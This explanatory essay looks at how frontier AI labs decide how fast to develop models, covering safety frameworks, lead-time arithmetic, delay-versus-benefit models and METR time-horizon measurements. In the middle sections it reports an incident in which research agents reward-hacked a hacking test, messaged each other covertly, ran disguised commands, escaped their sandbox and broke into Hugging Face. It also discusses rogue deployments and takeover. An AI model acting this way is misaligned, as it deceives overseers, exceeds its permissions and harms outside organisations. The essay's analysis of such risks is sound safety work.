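# Rapid AI progress as benefit and danger: how frontier labs judge the pace

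## What a lab decides when it decides how fast to go

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. How quickly their models improve depends partly on research and computing power, and partly on the labs' decisions about when to start training the next model, who can use it, and what protections to require first. Leaders of these labs say that fast progress brings both the benefits they promise and dangers that their protections may not be ready for in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned both in a post of 27 December 2025 advertising for a Head of Preparedness, who would lead the company's work on the dangers of new models. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as writing that models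 are "improving quickly" and can do "many great things", and that they are also "starting to present some real challenges".

One of the challenges was computer security. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI seeks new "Head of Preparedness" for AI risks*, models had become good enough at it to find critical vulnerabilities on their own. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a model finds such a flaw in a web browser's code and writes an exploit (a short program that uses the flaw) to check that the flaw is real. A developer can use this result to repair the browser, but a criminal can use it to break into the computers of everyone who has not yet installed the repair. The model does the same work in both cases, so a lab cannot simply train the helpful ability and leave out the harmful one.

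Speed matters here because repairs take time, and if defenders get the model some weeks before attackers do, they can use those weeks to make them. Altman's advertisement asked for help with this problem and with similar ones in biology and self-improving AI systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes both benefits and dangers in those areas. For example, knowledge that speeds up the search for cures can also make a biological weapon easier to build.

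### Where a lab can slow down

A lab can go faster or slower at several points in a model's life. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the lab builds a very large computer and trains a model on it to predict a huge body of data, piece by piece. In an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from this step and that later techniques mostly draw out abilities the model already has. He notes that GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason productively in written steps. Engineers do not choose these abilities one by one, and nobody could tell beforehand that a given improvement in prediction would bring them.

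Pretraining is dangerous because it leaves the lab with a model whose abilities it does not know and that others can steal, even though the model has so far only predicted text. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, so a thief who copies them has the model without the filters the lab would have put around it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic gave better protection of the weights as one of two reasons for delaying its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027.

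Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Many labs now want agents, models that carry out long jobs with tools, so the tasks include writing and running code, and the model is already acting while it is being trained. It may learn to get a high score without doing the task (reward hacking), to deceive, or to enter systems it has no permission to use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists all three as forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Because good behaviour is least certain at this stage, the lab relies on a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training should run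 without any live internet access.

Then the lab's own staff start to use the model. This internal deployment can come long before a public release, or without one. The model now works on real code and data, perhaps including its successor's software. It could also be working on the programs meant to contain it. The *Preparedness Framework* mentions a model that sabotages safeguards over time by planting vulnerabilities in their code. Internal use also affects the pace, because if each model helps build a better one, the intervals between models may shorten. Labs call this recursive self-improvement, and "full" recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

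A lab can give outsiders different degrees of access. In a limited release, only chosen organisations or testers get the model, or only they get its most dangerous abilities. The lab knows who they are, which helps prevent misuse, but anyone who stole a tester's account would still get the full abilities, and defenders who are not on the list go without. In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model. Some of those people will try to get round its refusals, and a trick that one of them discovers can spread to the rest.

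Withholding a finished model from the public does not stop a lab from training its successor, and researchers can use the withheld model to write the code. They may even have more computing power for this, since no customers are using the model. Risks also arise before release. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing an investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in.

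All this happened in testing, and no decision about a product launch would have prevented it. OpenAI later stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented it, a belief based on tests the company ran afterward. If it is right, OpenAI's customers had protections that its own experiment lacked. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before the model goes to customers.

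### How a test result becomes a duty

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model's capability from causing harm, such as training for good behaviour, filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection against theft. Safeguards cost money. OpenAI estimated the computing cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the cost of running the models it monitors. Labs therefore try to match the strength of the safeguards to the ability of the model. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab says it must have stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the published policy that links these thresholds to the safeguards they require. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

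OpenAI's framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm (death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) through an existing route. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route to such harm that has no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys the model, and suitable security while it develops it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never means to release the model. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

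GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is an example. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. According to OpenAI, testing began with ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, on which Astra scored 100 per cent. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While working on these, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built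 working attacks on both.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, so the company had to guard against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as before release. A High rating would have restricted development much less. At that level, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get the model, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

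Turning a score into a rating takes judgement. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, but OpenAI judged that success against them was enough evidence. If it erred, it was by being too cautious. But the same company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the promised duty followed from the published result, but it is much harder to check whether the result was right.

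A framework can also place its checks too late. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its current one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. That would put a checkpoint inside training, where a rule about releases has no effect.

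### From a pause to pacing

Calls for labs to slow down deliberately are older than these policies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said that nobody was planning for or managing advanced AI with enough care. The signatories included Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and, according to The Decoder, three DeepMind researchers. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but the pause did not happen.

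Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause is only as useful as the work a lab can do during it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had very few examples of those failures to study. He compares studying those models for such failures to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do show these failures, and researchers can learn from them.

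For misalignment research, this seems a good argument, but it does not answer the letter's complaint about planning. Labs could have agreed on outside inspection or common standards in 2023 without a stronger model to experiment on, and Amodei himself now lists time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down. He is also judging, three years later, a request that his own company would have had to follow.

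In January 2026, Amodei still wanted only limited rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he thought much stronger action might one day be right, but only on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He held that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face agents had also shown a degree of misalignment that he thought could have caused catastrophic damage in a more capable group.

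OpenAI had announced in August, before Amodei's essay, that it had temporarily slowed its training, and on 6 September Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns, as Exame recounts. Altman responded to the essay by saying "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

Pacing means slowing capability gains enough for safeguards to keep up, without stopping development. This is narrower than the pause proposed in 2023, and the labs' leaders insist on the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, calls it "imperative" to go on building smarter AI but also asks for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes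 relative to people. In a post the previous December, Altman had also described both benefit and danger, but he asked for better measurement and better safeguards. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were also treating the speed of progress as something to adjust.

### What a lab has to answer

A lab that agrees it should sometimes go slower still has to decide by how much and at which stage. Its leaders have to ask what danger another month of fast progress adds, and what patients, defenders and others who stand to gain would lose from a month's delay. They need to choose a measure of how fast capabilities are improving and use that evidence to estimate when a model will cross a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. They also need to know whether the present safeguards still work on the present models and, if new ones take many months to build, how early to move people and computing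 power to that work. They have to decide when to release a model and to whom, whether its training or its use inside the lab has to wait too, and what to do if the lab slows down and its competitors do not.

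## Weighing the danger of fast progress against the cost of delay

Labs that propose to slow down argue that models are gaining ability faster than people can learn to protect against it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The capability of the best models grows by a roughly steady factor, doubling every few months.
2. A new safeguard takes calendar time, because people have to design it, try it on real models and repair what fails.
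3. Capability keeps growing while they work.
4. So the faster it grows, the more capability a lab gains without a matching safeguard before they finish.

The size of the gap is the factor by which a measure of capability grows between seeing the need for a safeguard and having one that works. If this safeguard lead time is L and the measure's doubling time is d, the factor is 2^(L/d).

Suppose a new monitoring system takes 12 months to build. If capability doubles every seven months, models will be about 3.3 times as capable when the system is ready as when work began. If capability doubles every four months, they will be 8 times as capable. To keep the increase to 3.3 times at the faster rate, the lab would have to finish the system in about seven months. Both doubling times are within the range that researchers have estimated for the length of task a model can complete. A lab that cannot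 build its safeguards any faster can still reduce how much capability grows in the meantime by pacing, which means lengthening the doubling time.

The formula leaves out a good deal, most importantly that doubling the measure need not double the danger. Suppose a certain attack takes a skilled person a week. A model that goes from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks still cannot carry it out, but a later doubling, from half a week to a week, could make the attack possible. Eightfold growth might therefore add no danger, or far more than eight times as much. A lab also cannot easily tell which doubling will matter. Jakub Pachocki, in his November essay for OpenAI, expects the next gains in pretraining to bring new transformative abilities, and admits that he does not know what they will be and that the company may not be testing for them.

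Old safeguards may also cover part of the new capability, so some of the growth during the lead time may be protected. Starting early reduces the growth a lab faces. If it has already done six months of the work when the need becomes clear, and the doubling time is four months, it faces growth of 2.8 times instead of 8. The formula also treats d as fixed, which Dario Amodei disputes.

### Is the doubling time itself shrinking?

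One of the two reasons Amodei gave in September 2026 for slowing down was that AI now speeds up AI development. He wrote that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that labs should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". If he is right, d falls with each generation of models, and the longest tolerable lead time gets shorter each year.

Pachocki also reports a steep acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026, but explains it differently. He attributes most of it to long-term research and spending on computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The difference matters for forecasts because spending can level off, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep shortening the time between models.

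Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that automating tasks makes progress faster. He was responding to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research its Claude models now lead. He recalls that a year earlier, many people expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship only moderately faster, with unclear gains for users. He expects the same in AI research, because people will still have to do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify exactly. He makes an exception for full recursive self-improvement, where he thinks people could lose control, and he would rather regulate that closed loop than limit computing power. He largely agrees with Amodei about what the danger would look like, but not about how near it is.

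### What the agents did in July

Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. On 12 May one agent asked the others for a missing file by leaving a note on an internal server that supplied software to the sandboxes. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the messaging and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the next problem did not know about the messages or what they meant.

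On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage. Security staff blocked a route they knew of and rebuilt the server, which unintentionally erased the messages. The company resumed testing its models' hacking skills, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had also weakened the safeguards for the test because it wanted to see what the models could do.

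Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on the risks of misaligned AI, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, using about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Greenblatt writes that the agents took only a few hours to find a way of cheating that worked on every task. However, they had read a paper about the test and believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They set out to fool the scorer, and most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so days of hacking could not have improved their results.

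The agents cooperated in a new way. They divided up the work, and some ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases the investigators saw were obvious trials, and Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Some noticed that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on to get the solution.

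Between 10 and 12 July, the agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, and the next day it connected the activity to the intrusion Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

OpenAI attributes this to four patterns of misalignment: the agents gamed their rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI found only in retrospect that infrastructure probing and unauthorised messages had been increasing during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved.

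Outsiders can confirm some parts of this account better than others. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for the behaviour in May and June and for the last week inside its network. The same is true of its safeguards, which the investigators had agreed not to assess. But much of what OpenAI disclosed reflects badly on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

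Those missed signs are perhaps the most useful detail for the argument about pace, because the lead time L begins only when a lab sees that it needs a safeguard. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between an internal team's first observation and the day the company understood the problem. A lab has to add that delay to the repair time.

### Would a more capable swarm be catastrophic?

Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe by taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of computers that someone controls without their owners' permission). He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is also the level at which OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe.

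The claim seems right. The agents found previously unknown flaws at two organisations and gained high-level access at both, while working on a test that gave them no reason to attack either one. More capable agents would have done more damage if nothing else had changed.

The dates have much weaker support. In 6 to 12 months, a measure that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.8 to 8, and one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. No one has shown that either rate of growth would take agents from a few clusters at two companies to machines all over the world, which run very different software and whose owners would be trying to remove the agents. Keeping control of that many machines also takes different skills from breaking into them. The July agents interfered with each other, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that a peer's programs were blocking its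 own and that the peer had ignored its requests to stop.

Misalignment may also change. Since July, OpenAI has quarantined the main model's weights and isolated its sandboxes better. If the company is right that the safeguards on its products would probably have prevented the break-in, a lab could avoid a repeat without new science by using them in its experiments too. Amodei would answer that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI itself expects many models from other developers, including openly available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and those developers may not monitor them at all.

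Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, reached a conclusion close to Amodei's. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she gives her personal view that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of a model that keep running secretly inside an AI company. These copies could recruit later, more capable models and weaken the company's security from within. As a commenter on her post pointed out, she is predicting a first step that could lead to a takeover, not a takeover within six months. She also admits that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, and that her claim that the incident was more than halfway to a takeover is what it "feels like".

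Cotra's alarm deserves some weight because she had read the transcripts and had expected something much milder beforehand. Still, she is judging models that do not exist yet. A lab can reasonably act on a danger this large without being sure of it, but it should not treat 6 to 12 months as a measured deadline.

### Could AI speed up the safety work as well?

If AI speeds up safety research by the same factor as capabilities research, the lead time L and the doubling time d shrink in proportion and the gap stays the same. For example, a lead time of 12 months with a doubling time of seven months leaves the same gap as a lead time of about seven months with a doubling time of four. On this view, faster progress is no more dangerous than slower progress, and rushing to build better models also produces better tools for controlling them.

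Pachocki expects AI to help a great deal with alignment and monitoring, but he thinks that help is unlikely to keep up with the full acceleration AI could bring to pretraining. He cites as evidence OpenAI's experience in mathematics, where it had been giving its models open problems for more than a year and, after one upgrade, they began solving them one after another. He thinks pretraining research could see a similarly rapid series of advances as soon as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

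This is an analogy, and Pachocki notes that machine learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. He gives no comparable evidence about safety research. One reason to side with him is that some of the lead time is not spent on research. Companies have to install repairs, staff have to review a change before they trust it, and a test for rare bad behaviour may have to run for weeks. AI can shorten these only in part. If half of a 12-month lead time is of this kind and AI makes the other half four times as fast, L falls to seven and a half months. It would need to fall to seven to offset a doubling time of four months.

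### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor object to the idea that danger follows capability so closely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but are not separate species with their own plans. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks stand between a new ability and its effects, "both good and bad". Companies have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators, which he expects to take decades.

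An attacker, however, does not have to do any of that, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new tool. Their main example is software that searches for vulnerabilities automatically. Such programs have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, with deeper access to their own systems, and software became safer as a result. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore direct public effort toward resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, instead of restricting models. This would include helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

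This is a good argument against assuming that an eightfold gain in capability means eight times the harm, but it is less persuasive against slowing down. The transition the two authors describe was rough, and they concede that for a time teenagers could bring down leading websites. Resilience also takes time to build, and a hospital that has to replace old software probably has a longer lead time than a lab. The authors accept that testing before release could help by giving defenders more time to prepare. They oppose a permanent system of government control over models, arguing that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

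The July incident also doesn't fit their account very well. It happened without any hospital or bank having to adopt anything. The agents were already working inside a company that had given them computers, network connections and a goal, and the harm spread from there to another company within days.

### When more time does not help

Another group of critics accepts that the danger is great but doubts that an extra year would reduce it. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his November 2026 essay, he rejects the image of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the risk depends on how companies build the models, and that they can make it very small with the right choices.

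Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed that essay in his newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei doesn't explain why careful work should also be enough for much more capable ones. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz says he doesn't explain how the company would discover this in time.

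Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with anything like present methods would almost certainly doom humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want an indefinite worldwide ban, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

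If they are right, a year's delay would do almost no good, but that does not justify going at full speed, because a method that will not work next year does not work now either. The sensible conclusion would be not to build superintelligence. Bostrom, who mostly favours an early launch, reaches the same conclusion from his own model when he sets the initial risk extremely high and safety progress close to zero.

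Nobody can know beforehand whether a sufficient method exists. Researchers can at least test their methods on the failures of current models, but a lab that uses its extra year this way should say in advance what result would persuade it to stop. Pachocki comes closer to this than Amodei does, because he wants developers to agree not to pass a set level of capability until they have reached a definite milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

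### What a year of waiting costs

Slowing AI progress could also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, mostly of disease and old age, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

Delay would also reduce economic output. If AI added one percentage point to the world's annual growth, a year's delay would leave output about 1 per cent lower in every later year, a loss of more than a trillion dollars a year at the present size of the world economy. Defenders would also have to wait for better tools, since, as Amodei notes, the same systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The harm to defenders depends on what the lab delays.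 If it withholds a finished model that finds flaws in browsers, those flaws stay open. If it only postpones training the next model, defenders can keep using the present one, which may already find flaws faster than they can repair them.

Lives are the easiest of these costs to compare with the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that advanced AI would soon prevent almost all deaths, but that launching it might kill everyone. Waiting for a year then loses 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. To save as many of them as it loses, the delay must cut the chance of killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points, or one in 133. (It can be slightly less when the risk is high, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

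Whether a year's work can do that depends on the starting risk. If it is 10 per cent, researchers would have to remove about 7 per cent of it, bringing it down to 9.3 per cent. That seems modest if Amodei is roughly right about what they could achieve in that time. If the starting risk is 1 per cent, they would have to remove about three quarters of it, which is a lot to ask of one year. People who argue about delay are therefore often arguing about the starting risk, for which no one has a reliable estimate.

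The calculation also assumes that the whole world waits. If only one lab waits, other labs' models can still provide many of the benefits and can still cause the catastrophe, so the delay forgoes less benefit and reduces the risk by less.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones models the economic side of this choice. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Running the AI longer makes people richer but also makes extinction more likely.

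A bare version of the problem shows how the answer comes about. Let g be the annual growth that the AI brings, δ the annual risk of extinction, c a person's consumption and u(c) the wellbeing it gives. After T years, expected wellbeing is e^(−δT) × u(c), where c has grown by a factor of e^(gT). The planner should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ,

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years' worth of consumption. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another pay rise.

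How long the planner runs the AI depends heavily on how much extra income adds to wellbeing. If the AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Suppose it is worth six today. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction over that time. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

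Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. Someone who is already well off may not want to risk extinction for a larger house, but may be more willing to do so for a longer life, because what they stand to lose is also years of life. Medical gains are therefore a much stronger argument for speed than economic growth.

### Bostrom's timing models

Bostrom's paper is about medicine almost entirely. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation, and when. In his simplest model people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life whenever

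(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97 per cent. With a gain of only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the cut-off falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, so a lab can't use it to decide whether to wait a year. Bostrom then models a risk that falls as safety research advances. When the initial risk is low, the best policy is usually to launch at once. When it is higher, the best policy is to wait, mostly for less than ten years. An early launch is also better if safety research is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best wait is longest when research moves at a speed between these extremes.

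He then distinguishes delay before advanced AI is ready from a pause after it is ready but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. A pause of a few months or years at that point often does more good than an equally long delay earlier. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developers run safety tests and decide after each one whether to launch or keep working. This works better than setting a fixed date, provided they are willing to act on a bad result.

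For a frontier lab, this would mean training quickly and deploying slowly. The Hugging Face incident casts doubt on this approach because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, with no launch planned, whereas Bostrom treats the launch as the dangerous moment. If a model can cause harm while researchers are studying it, the pause he recommends is also risky, and a lab would need stronger containment before starting the pause. Bostrom does consider that the world could become more dangerous around the time such systems appear, for example because related AI makes new weapons easier to build. He takes this as a reason to keep the pause short.

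Some of his numbers also tilt the result towards speed. He assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the present figure. At that rate, a year's delay has to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. His rate makes more sense over several decades, as the people now alive grow old, than for the delays of weeks or months that labs are considering.

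### Slow benefits and future people

Bostrom assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. But when he discusses the AI that comes just before it, he notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. If trials, hospitals and factories still set the pace after superintelligence arrives, delaying a model's training by a year may postpone cures by much less than a year, because that work can continue with existing models. The bottlenecks Narayanan cites against fears of sudden harm weaken the case for hurrying in the same way.

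Slowness alone does not have this effect. A one-year delay that pushes every later cure back by a full year still leads to about a year's worth of additional deaths, though they happen later and more of them are among people not yet born. The table gives the break-even point for a few simple cases.

| Assumption | Cut in the chance of killing everyone that a year's delay must bring |
|---|---|
| AI soon prevents almost all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 percentage points |
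| A year's delay postpones those benefits by only three months | 0.19 points |
| AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| AI soon prevents almost all deaths, and 100 future people count for each person now alive | 0.007 points |

Counting future people changes the answer most, because extinction would prevent all of their lives while a year's delay would prevent few or none. Bostrom deliberately left them out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). In the forum version, he warns readers against fixating on the numbers and acknowledges that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reply in the paper's forum discussion defends leaving out future people, arguing that voters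 and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

That may be true of governments, but it does not show that they are right, and most people do care about some of those who come after them. Even among people now alive, the old and the sick have more reason to want AI soon than the young and healthy do. Whether someone wants to wait may also depend on whether they are thinking of their children or their parents.

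Counting future generations does not justify waiting for ever, because something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a major war, could destroy humanity in the meantime. In a model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom reviews, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly improvement in safety falls to the level of this background risk. If the background risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, the world should keep waiting as long as each year raised the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.1 per cent. Aschenbrenner (2020), which Bostrom also reviews, argues that faster growth could even make long-run survival more likely, by shortening the period in which people can build weapons capable of ending civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

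## Measuring how fast capabilities improve

Whether a safeguard arrives in time depends on how quickly capability doubles, so a lab needs a quantity it can measure. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, give percentage scores. But the best models soon get almost everything right on any one benchmark, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder benchmark that follows. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this left researchers unable to draw a long-term trend line. They have since found several ways around the problem, and the resulting estimates of the pace differ considerably.

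### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the working time of a skilled person. The tasks come from software and AI research, and range from a few seconds of work to more than 16 hours. Training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) takes a person about 45 minutes, for example, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. People attempt the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

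p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon at 50 per cent, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, would succeed 50 per cent of the time on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and 80 per cent of the time on tasks lasting only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those estimates make k about 0.58, and the curve then gives a 71 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task. The success rate that matters depends on the use. An attacker who can run a model a hundred times and needs only one success may not mind that it usually fails, while a company that can't check each result may need much better than 80 per cent.

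The hours refer to how long a task takes a human, so a model with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a 12-hour task far sooner.

### Why the doubling times differ

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and refitted the trend. The table shows the results and the yearly growth each implies.

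| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Old, or new with old estimates for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10-fold |
| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 17-fold |

Most of the spread comes from the starting year. Progress seems to have sped up around 2024, so a trend line that begins in 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the labs' spending on computing power and could no longer grow so quickly.

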